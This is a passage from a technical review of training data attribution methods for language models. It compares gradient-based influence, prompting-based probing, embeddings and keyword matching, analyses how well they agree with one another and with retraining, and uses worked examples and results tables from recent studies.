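| GREATS, half of each batch | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| ICA, half of each batch | 80.2% | 80.5% |

Scoring Yahoo with the Llama model took 808 seconds with ICA, 1,004 with GREATS and 3,194 with LESS, of which 1,800 were extra training. ICA took about 20% less time than GREATS, a much smaller reduction than the ninefold one that Jiao and colleagues report for probing.

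These results make ICA a reasonable alternative to gradients for choosing fine-tuning data. They are weaker evidence that the methods rank the same examples highly, because two different selections could both leave out most of the corrupted solutions. A rank correlation between the ICA and LESS scores would test that directly, without further training.

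## How far different attribution methods agree with one another

Prompting and the gradient inner product rank the examples in Alpaca similarly, but they rank most other data very differently. The agreement between other attribution methods provides a baseline for judging these results. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* argues that gradient-based methods all approximate, in different ways, the effect of training the finished model a little further. If so, their rankings should be similar, but there is no such reason to expect them to match rankings based on shared words or similar meaning.

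### Twelve methods on the same documents

In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared embedding similarity with four gradient-based methods on BERT models. Some simple gradient methods correlated strongly with slower ones that use the Hessian, while embedding similarity correlated only modestly with gradients. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, extended the comparison to newer models and twelve methods, which draw on four sources of information:

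- Gradients: the plain inner product, a version with every gradient scaled to length one, the Adam-adjusted version from LESS, and an influence function with an approximate Hessian.
- Internal states: the model's final-layer vector for the last token, the average of its final-layer vectors, and a summary of its attention patterns.
- Embeddings: two separate embedding models with 8 billion parameters each.
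- Word overlap: three standard measures of shared words, including the keyword-matching formula BM25.

Prompting was not among the twelve, so the study provides context for the probing results but no direct test of them.

The comparison used 35 models, made by fine-tuning seven base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets (general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and a fact-tracing benchmark). All were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. For each model, the comparison covered 1,000 random documents from its dataset.

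Functional alignment measures how far two methods agree. It is the correlation between their rankings of the documents for one target, averaged over targets. It was computed in three ways, using Spearman correlation, Kendall's tau, and a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

Each method represents a document as a vector, and the dot products of these vectors form a table of similarities between documents. Representational alignment compares two methods' tables on a scale from 0 to 1 and doesn't involve a target.

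Cross-method predictability uses 2,000 random pairs of documents for each target. A small classifier receives the difference between the two documents' scores under one method and predicts which document the other method ranks higher. It trains on 80% of the pairs, and the result is its accuracy on the other 20%, where guessing would score 0.5.

### Agreement within and between groups

Methods that draw on the same source of information generally agreed best, and only pairs of such methods had a predictability consistently above 0.75. Among pairs that draw on different sources, only word overlap and embeddings exceeded 0.65. The rank correlation between gradients and embeddings was negligible, lower than in the BERT study.

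There were exceptions within the groups. Predictability between the Adam-adjusted gradient and the influence function was only 0.56 on the general instructions and 0.67 to 0.76 on the other four datasets, so the average over all five was below 0.75.

Schoenegger and Roth also examined the five nearest neighbours of individual documents, using the Olmo 3 model and four of the methods. The table gives the largest overlap they found for each pair of methods, so most documents had less overlap than it shows.

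| Methods compared | Fact tracing | Maths | Code | Reading comprehension | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and BM25 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gradient and embedding | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Gradient and last-token state | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| BM25 and embedding | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
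| BM25 and last-token state | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Embedding and last-token state | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Gradients and BM25 never shared more than two neighbours. Shortlisting documents by keyword matching before computing gradients could therefore exclude most of the documents that the gradients would have ranked highest.

The pattern of agreement between methods was fairly stable across models and datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, Schoenegger and Roth built a tree that joins the most similar methods first, then correlated the trees. Average correlations were between 0.74 and 0.99 when only the model changed and between 0.71 and 0.86 when only the dataset changed, so the choice of data seems to matter somewhat more than the choice of model.

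They also report that the dataset and the model each explain at most about 1.4% of the variation in agreement. But their statistical model gives each dataset a single effect that applies to every pair of methods. It can't detect a dataset that raises agreement for one pair and lowers it for another, so the result doesn't rule out the kind of dependence on data that Jiao and colleagues found for prompting.

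### Whether the Hessian changes the order

Jiao and colleagues compared prompting with the inner product rather than the full influence function. They justified this choice with one further experiment, ranking the Alpaca examples with Pythia-1b by both the inner product and an EK-FAC influence function. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.91.

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, offer an explanation for such close agreement. Let v be the sum of the targets' gradients. The inner product multiplies each training gradient by v, and the influence function multiplies it by H⁻¹v. If these two vectors point in nearly the same direction, the rankings are nearly the same. In a test with logistic regression on 150 points, ten of them mislabelled, the angle between the vectors was 0.66 degrees and the two sets of scores were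 almost perfectly correlated.

They argue that, for larger angles, the order stays the same among gradients in some regions. In the remaining regions the order can change, but both scores still agree on whether an example helps or harms. They conclude that the difference matters little in practice. That conclusion is reasonable for removing harmful data, but less so for choosing the best 1,000 examples from a pool in which most examples help.

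The argument also treats the scores as rough measures of angle and ignores gradient length. In the earlier two-parameter example, the inner product ranked A first only because A's gradient was three times as long as B's. If the two gradients had length one, both scores would rank B first.

Yang and colleagues' own test on a small neural network goes against the idea that the order is preserved. It used 200 points, 20 of them mislabelled. The inner product separated the mislabelled points from the rest, but the influence function mixed them together. Yang and colleagues count this in favour of the inner product, which may well be the better tool for finding wrong labels. The two rankings still differed considerably, although Jiao and colleagues cite the paper as showing good consistency.

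The choice of Hessian approximation may matter as much as whether to use one at all. On five image datasets with noisy labels, Yang and colleagues removed the 5% of training images that each method ranked as most harmful. Average accuracy was 81.7% with the inner product, which leaves out the Hessian, 82.1% with LiSSA and 81.3% with EK-FAC, compared with 80.9% when no images were removed. These differences are small, and of the two Hessian methods, one scored higher than the inner product and the other lower.

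Schoenegger and Roth got a very different result from the 0.91. In their discussion, they describe the rank correlation between gradient similarity and their Hessian-based score as "negligible". Elsewhere they write that gradient- and Hessian-based methods correlate more than methods from different groups do, so the value may be small but positive. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Jiao and colleagues | Schoenegger and Roth |
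|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia-1b | Seven models, each fine-tuned on five datasets |
| Examples ranked | About 52,000 | 1,000 for each model and dataset |
| Treatment of targets | Average the scores over 100 targets, then rank once | Rank for each target, then average the correlations |
| Hessian | EK-FAC | A simpler formula from an earlier method, DataInf |
| Sign of a helpful example | Positive for both scores | Positive for the inner product, negative in the printed influence formula |

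### High pairwise accuracy without rank correlation

Despite the negligible correlation, Schoenegger and Roth report high predictability between gradient similarity and the Hessian-based score. They conclude that two methods can disagree on the full ranking yet agree on which of two examples is more influential. Taken literally, this is impossible, because agreement on 75% of random pairs means a Kendall's tau of 0.5.

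The explanation must involve the classifier. It has one input, the difference in scores, and no constant term. All it can usefully learn is whether to follow the first method's order or reverse it. Schoenegger and Roth subtract the mean from the score differences before fitting it, but the mean is already close to zero for random pairs. They also fit a separate classifier for each target, so it can follow the order for one target and reverse it for another. Its highest possible accuracy is therefore about:

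accuracy = (1 + |tau|) / 2

An average accuracy above 0.75 implies an average absolute tau of at least 0.5, which corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 for normally distributed scores. If the average tau is still close to zero, the two methods must rank the training examples similarly for some targets and in nearly opposite order for others. This is an inference from the definitions. The published correlations are averages over targets, which would hide such a pattern.

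The two-parameter example shows how this could happen. The inverse Hessian is diag(0.25, 2), as before. Example A has the gradient (3, 0), B has (0, 1), and a new example C has (1.5, 0.5), halfway between them.

| Target gradient | Inner products (A, C, B) | Influences (A, C, B) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3, 2.5, 2 | 0.75, 2.375, 4 | −1 |
| (−1, 2) | −3, −0.5, 2 | −0.75, 1.625, 4 | 1 |
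| Average of the two, (0, 2) | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 1 |

The two methods rank the training examples in opposite orders for the first target and in the same order for the second. The average tau is therefore zero, although a classifier fitted to each target could correctly predict the order of every pair.

The bottom row averages over targets before ranking, as the preprint does, and there the two methods agree perfectly. So two methods can have a correlation of 0.91 after averaging and still agree poorly on individual targets. The published correlations between prompting and the inner product also compare scores combined over 100 targets, so they don't show whether prompting would trace a single answer to the same training examples as the inner product would.

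It is less clear that the real models produced opposite signs. The minus sign in the printed influence formula can't explain a near-zero average by itself, because it would reverse the ranking for every target and make the average strongly negative. Unless "negligible" was used loosely to describe a strongly negative value, something else must vary between targets.

DataInf approximates the damped inverse of the average curvature by calculating a damped inverse for each training example and averaging the results. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, two training gradients of 1 and 3, and damping of 1. If squared gradients measure the curvature, the average curvature is 5 and its damped inverse is 1/6, or about 0.17. DataInf instead averages 1/2 and 1/10 and gets 0.3.

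Apart from a constant factor, Schoenegger and Roth's formula equals the plain inner product with a fraction removed along each direction. These fractions add up to at most 1, so with many parameters only a few directions change substantially, and at most one can lose over half its weight. A large change in the rankings would require the training gradients to share a strong common direction. Reversing the rankings for about half the targets would require an even more particular arrangement, so the two measures may also have used mismatched scores.

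The representational measure can't resolve this. It multiplies each of two documents' gradients by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, and compares the results, so it applies H⁻¹ twice, whereas the influence function applies it once. It also wouldn't change if a method reversed the sign of every vector. The most useful check would be a histogram of the correlations for individual targets.

Schoenegger and Roth use predictability to argue that a low rank correlation doesn't necessarily disqualify a proxy. If signs do vary, this holds only when one knows which targets to reverse, which requires computing the score that takes more compute for at least some documents. They also suggest that agreement on pairs explains why methods from different groups perform similarly in downstream tests. But predictability between groups was mostly below 0.65, so agreement on pairs was weak too.

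### Answer format in gradient rankings

Two scores may also agree because both depend on some simple property of the data. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient similarity depends more on the task or on the format of the answer. They wrote the questions from each of five benchmarks (trivia, reading, maths, science and code) in seven answer formats, producing 35 datasets. Two formats were binary (such as True or False), four were multiple choice with different labels, and one was JSON.

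For example, a question about Australia's capital could be answered "True" in one dataset and "B" in another. If gradients mainly reflect the task, the two datasets should have similar gradients. If they mainly reflect format, the "B" dataset's gradients should be closer to those of maths questions with lettered answers than to those of the "True" dataset.

Kim and colleagues took 64 examples from each dataset and averaged the cosine similarity of their gradients over all pairs from two datasets. They then corrected for noise:

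corrected similarity of A and B = (average similarity between A and B) / √(average similarity within A × average similarity within B)

If gradients have an average similarity of 0.1 within each dataset and 0.04 between datasets, the corrected value is 0.4. Individual gradients that are only slightly alike can therefore produce a high corrected value.

Datasets for different tasks in the same format class had a corrected similarity of about 0.4. Datasets for the same task in different format classes had a similarity of about zero, no higher than datasets that shared neither task nor format class. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and in earlier checkpoints of some models from the start of pretraining onwards.

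Another analysis covered the published selections from LESS, which contain the top 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples for each of three target benchmarks. Examples with lettered answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for a multiple-choice benchmark as in the whole pool. Step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common for a reasoning benchmark, and short answers 1.9 times as common for a question-answering benchmark. None of the benchmarks' own data was in the pool.

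Training on lettered answers may improve performance on a benchmark that requires them, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. The result still weakens the claim that LESS finds examples that teach the reasoning a task requires.

Most of the formats also have very short answers, and the gradients cover only the answer. An answer like "B" has little content for the gradient to reflect, so format may matter less for the long responses in Alpaca. The averages include many pairs of unrelated questions from the same benchmark, so they can't show whether gradients connect two examples that contain the same fact.

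The neighbours that Schoenegger and Roth inspected partly fit this pattern. For one reading-comprehension question, all five gradient neighbours had numbers or dates as answers. For one coding task, the gradient neighbours shared a layout with one another but not with the target. BM25 often matched repeated phrases in the prompts, such as descriptions of a persona for the model to adopt.

Format could also explain some of the agreement between prompting and gradients on Alpaca. If both methods give higher scores to answers in the targets' format, they will agree in a pool where only some answers have that format, even if prompting is nothing like a training step. They would agree less in a pool of short trivia answers, where no example looks like an Alpaca response. This is untested, but one could use the rewritten benchmarks to test it, by running probing on the same 35 datasets and checking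 whether its scores also depend on format.

### An encoder that copies gradient rankings

Ordinary embeddings don't reproduce gradient rankings, but an embedding model can be trained to approximate them. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) compute gradient similarities for a modest number of training examples and targets, then train a small encoder so that the similarities between its embeddings match them. The trained encoder can score new examples from their text alone, without any more gradients from the large model.

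The training objective has two parts. One rewards a high correlation between the encoder's similarities and the gradient similarities over a whole batch. The other gives more weight to the most influential examples for each target. The gradients cover only LoRA parameters, and the scores leave out the Hessian.

With Qwen3-4B as the large model, Kachler and colleagues found that an encoder with 68 million parameters scored examples 35.2 times as fast as LoGra, and 18.3 times as fast as LoGra on a smaller Qwen model. After training on 300 samples, the encoder matched Qwen3-4B's gradient ranking better than the gradients of any smaller Qwen model they tried did. But they averaged each example's influence over all 800 targets before computing the rank correlation, so this result has the same limitation as the 0.91 from EK-FAC.

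They also tested whether the encoder could find particular training examples, using Pythia-1b. In one test, they hid 66 toxic examples among 10,000 in each of two pools. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the toxic examples rank first and about 0.007 for a random order. The other test measured what share of the training examples containing a given fact ranked in the top 50.

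| Method | Toxic examples, mixed pool | Toxic examples, uniform pool | Facts found in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.292 | 0.295 | 34.9% |
| Encoder before this training | 0.544 | 0.554 | 27.9% |
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 0.714 | 46.0% |
| Gradient similarity | 0.631 | 0.689 | 49.3% |
| LESS | 0.659 | 0.758 | 49.9% |
| DataInf | 0.152 | 0.176 | 47.2% |

Training the encoder closed roughly 80% to 90% of the gap between the original encoder and LESS, so much of what determines a gradient ranking must be recoverable from the text, at least on data like the training data. In the fact-finding tests, ranking by gradients found considerably more of the right examples than keyword matching did, which shows that gradients also carry some information about content.

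DataInf did about as well as gradient similarity at finding facts but far worse at finding toxic examples. This is further evidence that the approximation used by Schoenegger and Roth can produce a very different ranking from plain gradients. The Hessian may not be the only cause of the difference, because LESS also removes the effect of gradient length.

The encoder's speed advantage is smaller when its training time is included. In the mixed toxicity pool, scoring took 126 seconds and setup took another 247, compared with 4,801 seconds for LESS and 1,373 for gradient similarity. In total, the encoder was about 13 times as fast as LESS and almost four times as fast as gradient similarity. The advantage grows with the size of the pool because setup happens only once. In the Qwen experiment, the encoder had to score 25,000 examples before the time it saved over LoGra on the smaller model made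 up for its setup time.

The encoder's accuracy falls considerably on data unlike its training data, so a developer would have to compute new gradients and train it further for a new kind of text. Prompting needs no such setup, but it had a similar problem when the training examples and targets came from different tasks.

*Influcoder* also learns from gradients alone, so it can reproduce their errors. The encoder in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* learns from the measured results of thousands of small training runs. It takes much more work to set up, but its rankings don't depend on gradients being accurate.

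## Whether influence estimates are a sound standard of comparison

Agreement with influence functions counts in probing's favour only if influence functions are accurate themselves. On Pythia-1b, the probing and inner-product rankings had a correlation of 0.73 on Alpaca and 0.10 on short questions and answers. What this implies about the real effects of training depends on how well the influence scores correlate with those effects. If a is the correlation between probing and influence, and b the correlation between influence and the real effects, then the correlation between probing and the real effects must lie between

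ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] and ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

| Probing and influence (a) | Influence and real effects (b) | Possible range for probing and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.36 to 0.95 |
| 0.73 | 0.5 | −0.23 to 0.96 |
| 0.73 | 0.25 | −0.48 to 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | −0.34 to 0.52 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.94 to 0.99 |

An agreement of 0.73 between probing and influence estimates guarantees that probing correlates positively with the real effects only if b, the correlation between influence estimates and those effects, is above 0.68. If b is low, the Alpaca result is almost no evidence about whether probing is right, and the poor agreement on other data isn't evidence against it.

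### Retraining and seed noise

Retraining without an example is the most direct way to measure its effect on the target loss, but noise between random seeds can hide that effect. Suppose that leaving out an example raises the loss by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two single runs, one with the example and one without, then has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Estimating the effect of that one example with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 200 pairs of runs.

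Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split a method's expected error into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome over seeds)² + variance of the outcome between seeds

No attribution method can reduce the second part, because the data doesn't cause it. This part also limits the correlation any method can reach. If seeds cause half the variance in the outcomes, a method that predicts every average perfectly has a correlation of only 0.71 with single runs.

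Single-model attribution fixes the starting parameters and the data order, so that two runs differ only in their data. It measures an example's effect on one particular model, which is useful for explaining that model's answer. Someone choosing data for a future model cares more about the average effect over seeds, and would have to repeat the calculation for several seeds.

### The linear datamodeling score

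Removing many examples at once has a larger effect that stands out better from the noise. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses this to test a whole set of attribution scores:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, each missing the same share of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the target.
3. Predict each loss from the attribution scores. For most methods, this means adding the scores of the missing examples to the loss of the model trained on everything.
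4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

Suppose the model trained on everything has a target loss of 1.0, and a method estimates that removing A, B, C, D or E would change the loss by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 or −0.2. Five retrained models, each missing two examples, give these results:

| Missing | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
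| A, B | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| A, E | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| C, D | 1.1 | 1.15 | 4 | 4 |
| D, E | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 |

Two ranks differ by one place each, so the LDS is 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

Although the LDS compares subsets, it also tests the scores of individual examples. If the effects of removing examples add up, the Pearson correlation over many random subsets approaches the correlation between the predicted and true effects of single examples. The LDS is therefore a reasonable estimate of b.

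However, the test can miss the combined effect of duplicated examples. If each subset omits a random 1% of the data, only about one subset in 10,000 omits both copies of a duplicated example. The test also still requires hundreds of training runs, which is why Jiao and colleagues consider it infeasible for larger language models.

### Tail-patch tests

A tail-patch test takes much less computation because it starts from the finished model. It gives the model one more gradient step on the top k examples in a ranking and measures how much the probability of the target changes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, used this test on sentences written by two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on books from Project Gutenberg. Their method, DABGO, briefly trains one copy of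 the model towards the generated sentence and another away from it, then finds the training texts whose loss differs most between the two copies. TrackStar is a gradient method with a simplified curvature correction. The table gives the average change in the sentence's probability, in per cent.

| Ranking | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
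| Random | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

Keyword matching did far better than TrackStar, which barely beat random choice on Wikipedia, but Berdoz and colleagues left out one part of TrackStar's curvature correction. Their measure also treats an example that makes the sentence much less likely the same as one that makes it much more likely.

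As a check, they removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 examples from the Gutenberg data and retrained the model from scratch. Removing DABGO's top examples raised the loss most, which is consistent with the tail-patch results. But this check covered only four generated sentences.

The tail-patch test is nearly the same as the one-step training score, except that it trains on several examples together. It would be a good test of the weak link between prompting and a training step, but it can't show whether a ranking predicts what would happen if the model had never seen a given example.

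### Early evidence of fragility

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence functions with retraining on networks of increasing size. They began with a tiny network trained on Iris, a dataset of measurements of 150 flowers, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. The influence scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with retraining when they used weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, and 0.51 when they did not. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened the network from 8 units to 50, and it was lower in deeper networks.

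Because they used the exact Hessian, these failures can't come from a poor approximation of its inverse. They attribute the failures to the linear approximation, which becomes less accurate as the curvature grows. But each correlation is for a single test point and covers only the top sixth of the training points, at most 25 flowers. The effect of weight decay is too large to be chance, but the difference between 0.82 and 0.56 is less certain. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they found that even the retraining results were noisy.

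In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined these experiments and the procedures researchers use to validate influence functions. They consider the reason for the fragility still unclear.

### The proximal Bregman response function

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) offers an explanation for the mismatch, which is that influence functions answer a different question from retraining. Let θˢ be the parameters of the finished model, whether or not training reached a minimum. The proximal Bregman response function gives the parameters θ that minimise

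average of D(new output, old output) over the training data + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖² + ε × L(z, θ)

The last term gives z its extra weight ε, and the other two keep the model's outputs on the training data and its parameters close to what they were. The first term compares the outputs using the Bregman divergence:

D(u, uˢ) = L(u) − L(uˢ) − ∇L(uˢ) · (u − uˢ)

This is the gap between the loss at the new output u and a straight-line extrapolation from the loss at the old output uˢ. For a language model, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence does not depend on the correct next token, so the finished model has to preserve its own predictions on the training data, including its mistakes, while it adjusts to z.

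*Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the damped Gauss-Newton formula exactly answers this question for a very small ε. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers adopted this formulation because the original performed poorly in practice.

A two-step training run shows how far an influence estimate can differ from the effect of removing an example. The model predicts a single number θ, which starts at 0, and its loss on x is ½(x − θ)². With a learning rate of 0.5, training on 2 moves θ to 1, and then training on 4 moves it to 2.5. The target is 3, so the final target loss is 0.125. Without the first example, θ would end at 2, with a target loss of 0.5, so training on the 2 helped. But an influence function is computed only at the finished model, where extra weight on the 2 would pull θ down from 2.5, away from the target,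 so the 2 gets a negative score.

Both answers are correct, because training on the 2 helped early on but would do harm now. An influence function computed on the finished model is right for deciding what to train on next, but it can mislead someone tracing how the model learned.

Probing also starts from a finished model and estimates the effect of one more example, so it is closer to the proximal Bregman response function than to retraining. Even perfect agreement between probing and influence might therefore be weak evidence of which examples shaped the model. This hardly matters in the Alpaca experiments, because the examples were candidates for future fine-tuning. Unlike the proximal Bregman response function, however, probing does nothing to hold the model's other predictions in place.

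### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, gives the right sign in the two-step example because it tracks how each training example affects the rest of training. It starts with the gradient of the target loss at the final parameters and works backwards through the training steps. At each step, it reloads the parameters and the batch, calculates how much a little more weight on each training example would have changed the final loss, and passes the gradient back to the previous step. Adding up these effects across steps gives each training example's exact influence on the final loss.

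Extra weight of ε on the 2 would have raised θ by ε after the first step. The second step halves any difference in θ, so the final θ would be 0.5ε higher, which is closer to the target.

Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC in the single-model setting with EK-FAC and TRAK, which uses randomly compressed gradients and a curvature correction. When they removed random sets of 1% of the data, the LDS on an image classifier was 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for the next-best method. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other two did no better than guessing. MAGIC's score declined as they removed more data, up to 20%, because even an exact derivative gives only a linear approximation.

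These results would put b far below 0.68 for the usual influence functions on an instruction-tuned language model. But the comparison is a hard test for EK-FAC and TRAK, which estimate the average effect over many possible training runs. Even a perfect estimate of the average could predict a single run poorly if the effects vary a lot between seeds.

MAGIC is also a poor replacement for probing. Each target takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so 100 targets would take the same computation as 300 to 500 training runs. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights on the training examples lead to small, regular changes in the result. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, although starting the analysis after a few hundred steps can be enough to solve this.

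### The optimiser and the learning rate

Other methods approximate the training run more roughly. In *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy these methods lose by assuming plain gradient descent when the developers used AdamW. They left an example out of one batch at one step, repeated the rest of training exactly, and recorded the change in the final loss. They then computed the Spearman correlation between these changes and each of two estimates, one that assumes plain gradient descent and a new one that follows AdamW's running averages.

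| Model | Learning rate | Assumes plain gradient descent | Follows AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network (CNN) | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network (CNN) | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Correcting the optimiser roughly doubled the correlation on the language models. The better calculation gave a better ranking, which counts against the view that influence estimates are inherently unreliable.

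The learning rate matters about as much. The corrected estimate for Llama fell from 0.67 to 0.28 as the rate rose, and the highest rate in this test was less than a third of the 0.00002 that Li and colleagues used to fine-tune on Alpaca with the Nuggets selections. Errors build up because each step adds a small linear approximation, and larger steps make each approximation worse. Estimates are better for examples near the end of training because fewer steps follow them.

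The same reasoning applies to choosing data. Deng and colleagues found that selecting examples during training by their effect over the next few steps often worked as well as, or better than, selecting them by their effect on the whole run. Methods such as the one-step score are suited to this short horizon, even if they can't predict the result of a full retraining.

### Grammar and facts with a known source

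Researchers can avoid estimating tiny effects by controlling where a model learned something and checking whether the ranking finds that source. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this for pretraining, with GPT-2 models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens:

1. They split the training text into sentences with a certain property and sentences without it. The property was one of four grammatical patterns or a fact such as the capital of Poland.
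2. They trained one model on all the text and another on only the sentences without the property.
3. They kept the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
4. For each of these, they ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than an almost identical incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

With the best method for each pattern, this share reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 51% for the form of wh-questions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", it was 30%, while BM25 scored 100%. For facts, it was at most 35% in a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text and 26% in Wikipedia, though BM25 did worse.

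K-FAC was the best method on all four grammatical patterns, and the version without curvature was consistently the weakest. This supports the argument that better curvature estimates improve influence functions. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind.

A low share doesn't necessarily mean the ranking is wrong. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but a model could learn from it that "boy" goes with "his". Only retraining without these sentences would show whether they had the effect K-FAC predicted. The results for facts are harder to defend. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both halves.

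The test for facts is also noisy. Filtering the mixed collection lowered the number of facts the model recalled by about 22 (3.7% of 601), but 52 facts were recalled only by the unfiltered model, so about 30 others must have been recalled only by the filtered one. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to interference between answers, since removing "Warsaw" also removes a wrong answer to other questions about capitals. They trained with only one seed, so some of the 52 losses may be due to chance rather than the missing sentences, and no ranking could trace those to a source.

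Another weakness that matters in practice is that the rankings worked poorly for reflexives and words such as "anymore" without the incorrect sentence for comparison, and the inner product and probing scores compared on Alpaca use only the correct answer.

### Why repeated facts disappear from gradient rankings

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used invented facts to find out why fact tracing fails. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about new functions that always return the same value, and on rules for sorting objects into queues. These facts could not have been in the model's earlier training data, so the documents that state them are the only possible source. If N documents state a fact, the score is the share of them ranked in the top N.

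With one document per function, TRAK found about 90% of the sources and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 per function, TRAK found fewer than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's score to zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient method found more than 32%. BM25 did well throughout because the function names and rule words are distinctive.

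Part of the cause is the loss function. The usual gradient includes a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. When the model predicts a fact confidently, this factor is small, so less predictable but irrelevant words can dominate the document's score. Yu and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient doesn't have this factor. They also averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one difficult setting, the two changes raised the inner product's score from 1% to 100%.

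The usual gradient correctly shows what another training step would do, but it is a poor guide to which documents the model learned the fact from. To test whether log-odds gradients do better on real facts, Yu and colleagues used the existing FTRACE-TREX dataset. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model with eight seeds, and measured how much factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means the ranking was better at identifying documents the model needed.

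| Method | Fall in accuracy, original score | Fall in accuracy, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 7% | 23%, with only the top ten tokens |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46%, with only the top ten tokens |

EK-FAC was the best method with either loss, which again favours methods that include curvature. The ordinary inner product predicted the effects of retraining poorly here, which is a problem for comparing probing with it. A prompting score that disagreed with the inner product could have been closer to the truth.

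Fact tracing and leave-one-out retraining can also conflict. If 50 documents state the same fact, a perfect leave-one-out score would be close to zero for each of them, as with duplicates, so it could fail a fact-tracing test completely. Removing the whole group, as in the FTRACE-TREX experiment, avoids the problem.

### Where simple baselines do as well

The DATE-LM benchmark, from Jiao and colleagues, tests attribution methods on selecting data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts. For fact tracing, they replaced names in the training texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, to make keyword matching less useful. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the selection tests, and the share of relevant texts in the top 50 for fact tracing. "Internal states" means ranking by the similarity of the model's representations, and "gradient cosine" is the inner product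 of gradients scaled to length one.

| Test | Random | BM25 | Internal states | Gradient cosine | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, average of seven tasks | 49.8 | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | – |
| Fine-tuning for general knowledge (MMLU) | 60.2 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 58.4 | 60.0 |
| Fine-tuning for maths (GSM8K) | 59.6 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| Fine-tuning for reasoning (BBH) | 65.6 | 62.5 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 64.2 |
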